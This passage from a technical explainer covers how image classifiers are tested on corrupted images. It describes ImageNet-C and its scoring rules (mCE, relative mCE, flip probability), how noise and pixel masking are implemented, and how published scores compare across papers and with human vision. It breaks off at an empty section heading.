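# Evaluating image classifiers on corrupted images and unseen classes

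## What is corruption robustness?

Corruption robustness is the degree to which an image classifier keeps giving the right answer when images are noisy, blurred, partly missing or otherwise degraded. An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and outputs one class from a fixed list, for example "hare" or "moped". Current classifiers are almost always neural networks, which learn their internal settings, or weights, from large sets of labelled images. They are usually judged by test accuracy, the share of correct answers on images not used in training. Modas (2022) points out in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* that these test images typically come from the same distribution as the training images, whereas a system in use will meet conditions that its training images did not cover.

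*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) lists mundane image problems such as sensor noise in low light, blur from a moving camera, and lost data packets that leave parts of a transmitted image missing. A corruption is a change of this kind, which degrades the image but was not chosen to fool a particular classifier. Its severity, or strength, depends on a parameter such as the amount of noise or the fraction of pixels removed.

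### Encoders, representations and linear probes

A colour photograph of a hare, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three colour values per pixel. The encoder, by far the larger part of the network, turns these into a much shorter list called the representation. ResNet-50, a widely used network with fifty layers, produces a representation of 2,048 numbers in the standard set-up that *Enhancing Contrastive Learning with Efficient Combinatorial Positive Pairing* (2024) follows. A small final step then uses the representation to choose a class. A linear classifier has a list of weights and an offset for each class. It multiplies the representation by the class's weights, number by number, adds up the products and the offset, and outputs the class with the highest total.

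Suppose a classifier has two classes and represents each image as two numbers. The weights for "hare" are (1, −1), those for "moped" are (−1, 1), and both offsets are zero. If the clean photograph of a hare has the representation (0.9, 0.2), it scores 0.7 for "hare" and −0.7 for "moped", so the output is correct. After noise is added, a person still sees a hare, but the encoder maps the noisy pixels to (0.4, 0.5). The scores become −0.1 for "hare" and 0.1 for "moped", so the output changes to "moped". The final step still uses the same weights and offsets, but the noise has moved the representation across the line that divides the two classes.

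A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the representations of a frozen encoder, whose weights stay fixed. For ResNet-50 and a hundred classes, the probe has about 205,000 trainable parameters, while the encoder has more than twenty million. The probe can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so its accuracy indicates how well the encoder has already separated them. *A Principled Framework for Multi-View Contrastive Learning* (2025) still uses this method, evaluating its encoders by training a single linear layer on top of them.

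Robustness can be improved in either the encoder or the probe. In *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations*, Ravula, Jordan and colleagues (2021) started from CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. They trained a copy of its encoder to take in a corrupted image and reproduce the original encoder's representation of the clean version. With 90% of the pixels set to zero, a probe trained on masked images reached 82.96% accuracy. A probe trained only on clean images with the original encoder, then used unchanged with the new one, still reached 78.1%. Most of the recovery therefore came from the encoder, and training the probe on masked images added about five points.

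Those percentages refer to ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that has been the main test bed for image classification for over a decade. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use as the test set. ImageNet-100 keeps 100 randomly chosen classes, which greatly reduces the computation needed. The version that Ravula and colleagues used has 126,689 training images and 5,000 validation images, 50 per class. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 is not comparable with accuracy on the full set, because the classifier chooses among 100 classes instead of 1,000.

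### The definition

The definition in general use comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Write $f$ for the classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images $x$ with their labels $y$, and $C$ for a set of corruptions, each of which is a function $c$ that turns a clean image into a degraded one. Clean accuracy is the probability that $f(x) = y$. Corruption robustness is

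$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big].$$

The inner part is the classifier's accuracy on images with corruption $c$ applied, measured against the labels of the clean originals. The outer part averages these accuracies over the corruptions, weighting each by how often it occurs. Mild blur and strong blur count as different members of $C$.

The weights are hard to set because Hendrycks and Dietterich intend them to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world, which is rarely known and differs from one use to another. A night-time security camera produces a lot of sensor noise, for example, while a camera on a moving vehicle produces a lot of motion blur. If classifier A has an accuracy of 80% on noisy images and 60% on blurred ones, and classifier B has 65% and 75%, both score 70% with equal weights. But B leads by 73% to 64% if four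 in five degraded images are blurred, and A leads by 76% to 67% if four in five are noisy. The benchmark Hendrycks and Dietterich built on their definition gives all its corruption types equal weight, which is a reasonable convention but not an estimate of any real frequency. A ranking of classifiers by such an average holds for that mixture of corruptions and may reverse for another.

Definitions also differ on whether the classifier may train on the corruptions in the test. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) restates the definition with the added condition that the training distribution contains none of the corruptions in $C$. Hendrycks and Dietterich only discourage training on the test corruptions, and ask researchers who do so to declare it. Under the stricter definition, the 82.96% above does not measure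 corruption robustness, because the encoder and the probe had both trained on images with 90% of their pixels masked. It measures how well a model copes with a corruption that its designers knew about in advance. This is useful for assessing a model that will be used with a camera with a known defect, but it is a weaker guide to how the model will cope with unforeseen defects.

### Average case and worst case

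In much of the literature, "robustness" means resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that an attacker computes against a particular classifier. Modas writes the search for such a perturbation as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises the classifier's loss on $x + \delta$, subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct class. The constraint keeps the change small; with $p = \infty$, for instance, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change that meets this constraint, whereas corruption robustness is average accuracy under changes that do not depend on the classifier.

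Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness do not determine each other. Random noise pushes an image in no particular direction, so a classifier may tolerate a lot of it and still fail under a far smaller change chosen to alter its decision. A guarantee against every change up to a small limit does not cover ordinary corruptions, which are larger. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, shifts a 224-by-224 colour image by a Euclidean distance of about 39 (0.1 times the square root of 150,528). The limit on adversarial changes is normally a small fraction of that, because they are usually meant to be invisible.

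Experiments on whether defending against adversarial perturbations also protects against common corruptions have given mixed results. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested five ResNet-50 networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The stronger this training had been, the more random degradations reduced the networks' performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, found that one adversarial defence, which attackers could already bypass, made predictions considerably steadier under common perturbations. The disagreement may be partly because Hendrycks and Dietterich used slight perturbations, while many of the degradations in the 2021 tests were heavy.

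### Degraded images, class proportions and new classes

Test data can differ from training data in several ways at once, and a drop in accuracy alone is not enough to identify which difference caused it. One possible difference is that the test images are degraded. Let $X$ be the image and $Y$ its class. Noise changes $P(X)$, the distribution of images, but not $P(Y|X)$, the relation of image to class, since a noisy picture of a hare still shows a hare. This is called covariate shift, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for its benchmark of artificial distortions. Wang and colleagues give a medical example, in which a network trained on one hospital's scans loses accuracy on scans from another hospital's equipment.

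Label shift is a change in the class proportions but not in how the images within each class look, as when a wildlife camera records more hares in one season than in another. A test on new classes shows the classifier kinds of object that were absent from its training data, so the true class may not be among its possible outputs. Ravula and colleagues, however, call their test on new classes "label shift".

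Corruption benchmarks isolate the first kind of change. Wang and colleagues note that every degraded image has a clean original, so the classes and their proportions are the same in both versions of the test. Any difference between clean and corrupted accuracy therefore comes from the corruption alone.

The assumption that the class remains identifiable after corruption weakens as severity rises. If a mask leaves so few pixels that a photograph of a hare and one of a moped become the same image, no classifier can get both right. Ravula and colleagues state the corresponding condition for their encoder, which can recover the clean representations exactly only if any two images that become identical under the corruption already had identical representations. Some of the accuracy lost at high severity is therefore unavoidable, and a raw score does not separate that loss from errors a better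 classifier could avoid.

Researchers can estimate how much information is left in corrupted images by training a network on them or by asking people to classify them. Li and colleagues trained a large network on their "Stickers" distortion, which covers parts of the picture with unrelated image patches. Accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so at least two-thirds of the distorted images were still classifiable.

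### Early comparisons with human vision

By 2015, networks had overtaken people on clean ImageNet photographs by at least one measure. Dodge and Karam cite error rates of 5.1% for people and 3.57% for a network, counting an answer as correct if the true class is among five guesses. But networks did worse on distorted images. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) describes an earlier test in which the same two researchers found that noise and blur hurt networks most on ImageNet. If people had failed on the same images, a loss of information in the images could have explained the networks' errors.

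Dodge and Karam tested this with 15 people recruited online and three networks. Both sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds under five levels of Gaussian noise and five of Gaussian blur. People saw each photograph first in its most degraded form and then in milder ones until they answered correctly, so they could not rely on memory of the clean image. On clean images, people averaged 92.9%, excluding one participant who scored 8%, and the networks did about as well. On degraded images, people did far better than the networks, even those given extra training on noise or blur. However, the study was small, and its dataset had only 25 training images per breed, which gave the networks little data for learning to handle noise.

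In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 82,880 trials, twelve kinds of degradation and sixteen everyday categories. Their observers worked in a laboratory and saw each image for only a fifth of a second. People were again more robust than three standard networks on nearly every degradation. Under strong uniform noise, one of the networks, ResNet-152, labelled almost every image "bottle".

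The same work corrected the earlier finding about extra training. Networks trained from scratch on a single distortion beat the human observers on that distortion by a wide margin, so the architecture could handle the task. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. The concern therefore shifted from noise in general to types of noise that the network had not been trained on.

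These results apply to the networks of that time. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 observers and found that the best models exceeded people on most of the 17 test sets, mainly because of larger training sets, though people and models still made different mistakes. In 2025 Li and colleagues tested six distortions that they designed to be rare even on the web. They gave 19 people two and a half seconds per image, and the best of their 58 models matched or beat the best human observers on most of the distortions. People still beat every model on the most severe version of one distortion, which breaks the picture into bent vertical lines.

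Li and colleagues avoided ordinary noise and blur because they found images with very similar defects in LAION-400M, a large collection of web pictures of the kind many current models train on. A model may therefore score well on noisy or blurred test images because it trained on similar ones. Wang and colleagues' definition requires a training set free of the test corruptions, and these models no longer meet that condition.

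## How do the standard benchmarks turn errors into a score?

The most widely used test of corruption robustness is ImageNet-C, a set of degraded copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Hendrycks and Dietterich released it in 2019 with a scoring rule, the mean corruption error. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still describes ImageNet-C as a standard benchmark, but recent papers no longer all use that scoring rule. They summarise results in several ways, and the choice can change which classifier ranks first.

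### What ImageNet-C contains

ImageNet-C has fifteen types of corruption in four groups.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise imitates the grain that appears because light reaches a sensor in discrete packets, and impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Brightness belongs to the weather group because it varies with daylight. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image.

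Each corruption type has its own five preset severities, numbered 1 to 5, which range from barely noticeable to nearly destructive. This makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Random elements, such as the pattern of fog, vary from image to image at the same severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Because the files are fixed, every classifier is tested on the same random corruptions, and a single score doesn't show how much it would change with new ones.

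The set is fixed and broad so that researchers cannot pick the distortions that suit their method. In one experiment, Hendrycks and Dietterich passed images through a standard noise-removal filter before a ResNet-50 classified them, and the network's overall score worsened from 76.7 to 82.1 (lower is better). They attribute this to the filter also smoothing away fine detail in images without noise, which cancelled the gains on noisy ones. A test with noise alone would probably have made the filter look like an improvement.

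The benchmark is meant only for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions in the earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), and softened this to a request in the 2019 version. Both versions supply four additional corruption types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Some later papers include these four in the test and so average over 19 types instead of 15.

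Hendrycks and Dietterich also applied the corruptions to smaller images. The best known of these sets is CIFAR-10-C, built from CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Many papers on training methods report results on CIFAR-10-C because it needs far less computation than ImageNet-C. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in the 2018 version of their paper that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

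### Corruption error and its mean

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for that type is the sum of the five error rates divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{E_{1,c}^{f}+E_{2,c}^{f}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{f}}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}+\dots+E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

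The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen corruption errors. Lower is better, and papers usually give it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction. Under JPEG compression, for example, AlexNet's error averages 60.7% over the five severities, so ResNet-50's corruption error of 77 corresponds to an average error of about 46.7%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors to put corruptions of different difficulty on a common scale. Fog tends to hide the object more than a change of brightness does, and AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of the foggy images but 56.5% of those with altered brightness. A raw error of 50% is therefore a better result on foggy images than on images with altered brightness. They add that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the plain average error.

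Dividing by AlexNet's error also weights the corruption types: a percentage point of error adds more to the mCE for types where AlexNet's error was lower. AlexNet's error was 92.3% under impulse noise and lower under a brightness change, so a point of error under a brightness change counts about 1.6 times as much. These weights depend on the error rates of one network from 2012, and not on how often each corruption occurs or how much harm a mistake would do.

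An invented example with two corruptions shows how the weights can reverse a ranking.

| | Error, corruption 1 | Error, corruption 2 | Mean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 80% | 40% | 60% | 100 |
| Classifier A | 60% | 30% | 45% | 75 |
| Classifier B | 70% | 22% | 46% | 71.25 |

Classifier A has the lower mean error, but classifier B has the lower mCE. A's error is three-quarters of the reference network's under both corruptions, so both of its corruption errors are 75. B's corruption errors are 87.5 and 55, which average 71.25. On corruption 1, A's error is 10 points lower than B's, which becomes a difference of 12.5 when divided by the reference network's error of 80%. On corruption 2, B's error is only 8 points lower than A's, but this becomes a difference of 20 because the reference network's error is 40%.

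A is the better choice for a user who expects equal numbers of images with each corruption, since it will make fewer mistakes. B's advantage depends on the reference network. If the reference had an error of 64% on corruption 2 instead of 40%, the two classifiers would tie, and above 64% A would lead on both measures. The choice of baseline can therefore change the ranking, though its effect on the scale of the scores is harmless.

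Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, avoid the problem by reporting the plain average error beside the mCE. The extra column lets readers see whether a result depends on the normalisation.

### Separating robustness from clean accuracy

A classifier can lower its mCE simply by becoming more accurate on all images, clean ones included. To measure how much a classifier loses when images are corrupted, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined a relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error $E_{\text{clean}}$ first:

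$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

The relative mCE is again the average over the fifteen types. The published formula lacks inner brackets, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted once from the sum of the five errors. The published results show that it is subtracted at every severity. Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50's error rises 22.8 points, from 23.9% to about 46.7%, and AlexNet's rises 17.2 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%. The ratio of these increases is about 133%, which matches the published 132% within rounding. Subtracting the clean error only once would give about 81%.

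The results from 2019 are history as a guide to current models, but they explain why the field adopted two measures.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
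| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images, and that robustness itself had barely changed. But the last three rows show that some designs of that period did improve robustness beyond the gain in accuracy. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images, yet has lower scores on both corruption measures.

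Relative mCE can favor poor classifiers because they have less accuracy to lose. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of clean images correctly, so its accuracy can fall by at most 56.5 percentage points, whereas ResNet-50 starts at 76.1%. A classifier that guessed at random among the 1,000 classes would have a relative mCE of zero, because it would err on 99.9% of images whether or not they were corrupted. ResNet-50 has a lower error than AlexNet on all fifteen corruption types, so its relative mCE of 105 is no reason to prefer AlexNet for degraded images. Relative mCE is useful mainly for comparing classifiers with similar clean accuracy.

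In *Burst Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler ratio with the same aim. They divide accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy and call the result the Score. They mainly study networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, but they also tested conventional networks for comparison. Averaged over 19 corruption types, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 40.85% and ResNet-34 had 39.74%. But ResNet-34 had the higher Score, 0.5421 against 0.5365, because its clean accuracy was almost three points lower. These differences are small, but researchers often claim improvements based on similar margins.

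### Flip probability on ImageNet-P

ImageNet-P, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released alongside ImageNet-C, tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. It consists of sequences of more than 30 frames, each sequence made from one validation image using one of ten kinds of change. In most sequences, every frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before. For example, the picture may shift sideways one pixel at a time, or gradually tilt or brighten.

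The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's output changes. Suppose there are $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and the output of classifier $f$ changes $k_i$ times in the course of sequence $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{FP}^{f}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m(n-1)}.$$

The denominator is the total number of steps. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 steps, so if the output changes three times, the flip probability is 10%. In noise sequences, each frame has fresh noise rather than slightly more of the previous frame's noise, so $k_i$ is instead the number of frames whose output differs from the output for the clean first image.

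ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences in which the object changes size. Its answer therefore changed between four and five times in 31 frames on average, even though the frames weren't designed to fool it. The mean flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's and averaged over the kinds of change, as with corruption error. ResNet-50's mean flip rate was 58.0%.

Flip probability does not measure whether the answers are right. A classifier that output "hare" for every image would have a flip probability of zero. Flip probability and mCE can also rank networks differently. VGG-19 had a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9% against 72.8%), so its predictions were steadier, but its mCE was higher. A camera system that tracks an object across frames may need steadiness as much as accuracy, and ImageNet-C alone does not measure steadiness.

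### What a single average hides

An average over fifteen corruption types can barely change even when the results for individual types change a lot. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for TDA, an existing method of test-time adaptation, which means updating a model on unlabelled test images before or while it classifies them. CLIP averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C without adaptation and 25.8% with TDA. But TDA lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6% and raised it on pixelated images from 33.0% to 38.8%. A user with a noisy sensor would therefore get worse results with TDA, even though the average is slightly higher.

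The fifteen types are also unevenly divided among the groups. Blur, weather and digital corruptions have four each and noise has three, so noise makes up a fifth of a plain average. Including the four additional types, one per group, raises that share to four nineteenths and may also make the test a little easier. ResNet-50's corruption errors from 2019 imply an average accuracy of about 39% over the original fifteen types. Zhang and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 has the same clean accuracy, report 40.85% over nineteen. A new method could therefore appear to gain about two points only because its average over nineteen types was compared with a baseline's average over fifteen.

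Averaging over severities hides a wide range of accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' results, ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 61.89% at severity 1 to 19.44% at severity 5. The ranking of networks can also change with severity. ResNet-50 leads ResNet-34 by about two points at severity 1, but ResNet-34 is slightly ahead at severity 5, with 19.70%. Reporting only severity 5 would therefore reverse the order these two networks have on average.

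### Why published scores are hard to compare

Papers from 2026 differ in nearly every choice described so far. *Later Is Better* (2026), which studies ways to speed up vision transformers, reports accuracy only at severity 5, on 5,000 images from each of two follow-up benchmarks. *SwordBench* (2026), which evaluates methods for editing a model's representations, uses only Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4. It omits severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible, and it omits other corruption types because only these two reduced accuracy consistently across the encoders tested. Selecting corruptions by their effect on accuracy is a sensible way to get a clear signal, but it makes the results weak evidence about corruptions in general.

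The mCE is now used mostly in new benchmarks, often with a new reference network. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of VGG16-BN instead of AlexNet's. The best network it tests, ConvNeXt, has an mCE of 0.75, or 75 on the percentage scale. This score is not comparable to an mCE of 75 on ImageNet-C, since the images, the classes and the reference all differ. *uTHCD-C* also gives the standard deviation over five divisions of the data into training and test sets, which the 2019 results lack. EfficientNet's mCE is 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so its apparent advantage over the reference network is smaller than the variation between divisions. MnasNet has an mCE of 1.85 even though its clean accuracy is above 97%, so high clean accuracy does not ensure a good corruption score on this task.

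*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. It uses 49 corruption types, 42 of them at three severities and seven that are either present or absent. Its rankings by mCE differ from its rankings by a relative measure, which compares the accuracy a model loses under corruption with the accuracy it gained from having the image. The rankings differ for the same reason as in 2019. Models of the Qwen family start with high accuracy and so tend to have a low mCE, while InternVL3.5 models keep more of the accuracy gained from the image but start with more moderate accuracy.

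Two papers that both report an mCE on ImageNet-C may not have used the same images. Fischer and Alemi note that researchers had processed the photographs in slightly different ways before feeding them to the network. For example, anyone who regenerates the corruptions but skips the final JPEG compression tests on slightly cleaner images than the released files. Fischer and Alemi took their data preparation and AlexNet figures from another group's paper so that their results would at least be comparable with that group's.

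They also describe how a comparison can accidentally become invalid. On CIFAR-10-C, their method lowered the mCE from their own baseline's 61.2 to 52.0. But they had trained both models with AutoAugment, a popular recipe for varying the training images, and learned only afterwards that its default settings include changes in brightness and contrast, which are two of the fifteen test corruptions. They concluded that their two models could still be compared with each other, since both had the same training images, but not with results in other papers.

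### Current scores

Developers of large image encoders now often report ImageNet-C scores. In *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's researchers trained linear probes on clean ImageNet images for a range of frozen encoders. DINOv3, which has about seven billion parameters and learned from unlabeled images, had the best ImageNet-C score.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
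| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |

These figures date from August 2025, and newer encoders may have done better. The results table in *DINOv3* labels the ImageNet-C column only as lower-is-better, so it is somewhat unclear how to compare its 19.6 with other work. If 19.6 is an mCE, the average error on corrupted images is probably around 15 or 16%, judging by AlexNet's errors. If it is an average error, the mCE would be roughly 25. Either way, the progress since 2019 is large, because ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and an average error of about 61%.

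Clean accuracy explains less of the corruption score here than it did in 2019, when networks with similar clean error had fairly similar corruption errors. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images, yet its ImageNet-C score is about 50% higher (worse). DINOv2 has the lowest clean accuracy of the five but the third-best corruption score. The encoders differ in training data, size and method, so we can't tell from the table which of these causes the differences in score.

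Differences in image resolution also make it difficult to compare these scores with older tables. The encoders in *DINOv3* received images 448 or 512 pixels wide, whereas *DINOv2* (2023) used images 224 pixels wide. At that lower resolution, an encoder from the OpenCLIP project scored 45.3 and the smallest version of DINOv2 scored 54.4. The higher resolution may explain part of the difference between those scores and the recent ones.

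For small images, the usual score is plain accuracy. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C by training on computer-generated pictures redrawn in the styles of paintings. They compare this with 92.78% for NoisyMix, then the leading training method for CIFAR-10-C on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Both figures cover the original fifteen corruption types; over all the types in CIFAR-10-C, their model scored 93.8%. They report the best of three training runs, so a typical run may be slightly lower, which matters when the lead is less than one point. The model's accuracy on clean images was 97.01%, so the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C now lower the best classifiers' accuracy by only three or four points on average.

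## How are noise and pixel masking applied and graded?

ImageNet-C supplies its corrupted images as ready-made files, but random pixel masking is not among its fifteen corruption types. Researchers who want masks, or noise of a different strength, have to write the corruption code themselves, and two programs with the same nominal setting can produce quite different tests. Below, $x_{ijk}$ is the intensity of a clean image at row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $k$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

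### Gaussian noise and clipping

Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every intensity:

$$\tilde{x}_{ijk}=\operatorname{clip}\big(x_{ijk}+\sigma n_{ijk}\big),\qquad n_{ijk}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Each $n_{ijk}$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The clip function sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1, because an ordinary image file cannot store values outside that range. A network can accept such values, so a program that passes the noisy image directly to the network may skip clipping.

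The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, expresses the strength of a corruption in decibels (dB). It compares the full intensity range with the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between clean and corrupted intensities:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.$$

A lower PSNR means a worse image, and each drop of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. Without clipping, the mean squared error of Gaussian noise is $\sigma^2$, so the PSNR is $-20\log_{10}\sigma$. That gives 20 dB for a σ of 0.1, about 10.5 dB for 0.3, and about 6 dB for 0.5, where the typical error is half the distance from black to white.

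Clipping makes strong noise noticeably weaker. YAMLE, a software library with a copy of the ImageNet-C code, lists the σ for each severity and clips the noisy image. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), Becker, Weiss and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs from COCO, a dataset used mainly for object detection, and measured the PSNR.

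| Severity | σ | PSNR by formula, no clipping (dB) | PSNR measured (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 21.9 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 14.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 8.4 | 10.6 |

If Becker and colleagues used the same σ values, clipping causes the gap between the last two columns. The gap grows from 0.4 dB at level 1 to 2.2 dB at level 5, where clipping removes about 40% of the squared error.

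Clipping also reduces contrast. In a black area, it removes negative noise but keeps positive noise, which raises the average brightness. With a σ of 0.5, black areas rise to an average of about 0.2 and white areas fall to about 0.8. Unclipped noise leaves the averages unchanged, so a paper that gives σ without saying whether it clips has not fully described its test.

Noise strength also depends on image size. For images 32 pixels wide or smaller, the code in YAMLE uses σ values from 0.04 to 0.10, so the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than level 2 on ImageNet-C. This is probably deliberate, since a small image has fewer pixels over which noise can average out, but it means that severity 5 is much stronger in ImageNet-C than in CIFAR-10-C.

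### Random pixel masking

Masking replaces some pixels with a fixed value and leaves the rest untouched:

$$\tilde{x}_{ijk}=m_{ij}\,x_{ijk}+(1-m_{ij})\,v_k.$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the pixel is kept and 0 if the mask removes it, and $v_k$ is the fill value for channel $k$. At masking rate $p$, each $m_{ij}$ is 0 with probability $p$. Ravula and colleagues used a fill value of zero, which is black.

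A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. Masking 90% of them leaves about 5,018, and masking 99% leaves about 502, a tenth as many.

A program can mask an exact number of pixels or decide on each pixel independently. With independent decisions, the number of masked pixels varies from image to image, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$ for $N$ pixels that are each masked with probability $p$. For a 224-by-224 image at 90% masking, this is 67 pixels, or 1.3% of the average number left unmasked, which hardly matters. But for a 32-by-32 image at 99% masking, an average of ten pixels stay unmasked, with a standard deviation of about three, so some images keep twice as many pixels as others.

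The formula uses the same $m_{ij}$ for red, green and blue, so a masked pixel loses all three values. If the program instead draws a separate mask for each channel, 90% masking still removes 90% of the values, but each position has a 27% chance ($1-0.9^3$) of keeping at least one of its three. About 13,600 positions then keep some information, compared with 5,018 under whole-pixel masking. Nearly all of them keep only one channel, so their colours are mostly wrong. Outlines depend more on brightness than on colour, so channel masking probably leaves shapes easier to recover at the same nominal rate.

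Impulse noise is the ImageNet-C corruption closest to masking. Hendrycks and Dietterich give bit errors as a typical cause. The noise overwrites randomly chosen colour values with 0 or 1, so the original values are lost, as they are under a mask. But about half of the replacements are bright instead of dark, and in the ImageNet-C code even level 5 overwrites only 27% of the values. An ImageNet-C score is therefore little guide to how well a network will classify images with 90% of their pixels missing.

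### Where the corruption comes in the pipeline

Before an image reaches the network, a program usually resizes, crops and normalises it. Normalising means subtracting the average intensity of the training images from each channel and dividing by the standard deviation. For networks trained on ImageNet, the average is roughly 0.45 and the standard deviation is roughly 0.225.

Noise with a σ of 0.1 is weaker when added after normalising than before. Added afterwards, it amounts to a σ of only 0.0225 on the original scale, which raises the peak signal-to-noise ratio from 20 dB to 33 dB. The order also changes the fill value of a mask. A zero inserted before normalising is black and reaches the network as about −2, while a zero inserted afterwards represents the average intensity, a medium grey.

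Resizing can undo part of a corruption. If a program adds noise to a large photograph and then halves its width and height by averaging, each new pixel combines four independent noise values, which halves σ. Resizing alters a mask more. After 90% masking and the same reduction, about a third of the new pixels blend at least one unmasked pixel with black, so the picture is dim and blotchy, and only about two thirds of its pixels are fully black instead of 90%.

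Ravula and colleagues masked pixels after cropping the images and before normalising them, so the masked pixels were black and the masking rates apply to the images that entered the network. The ImageNet-C instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, strongly favour testing on the saved files over generating the corruptions during the test, so that results are repeatable. Researchers can make masking studies repeatable too by saving the masks or publishing the code and random seed.

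### Scattered pixels, patches and blocks

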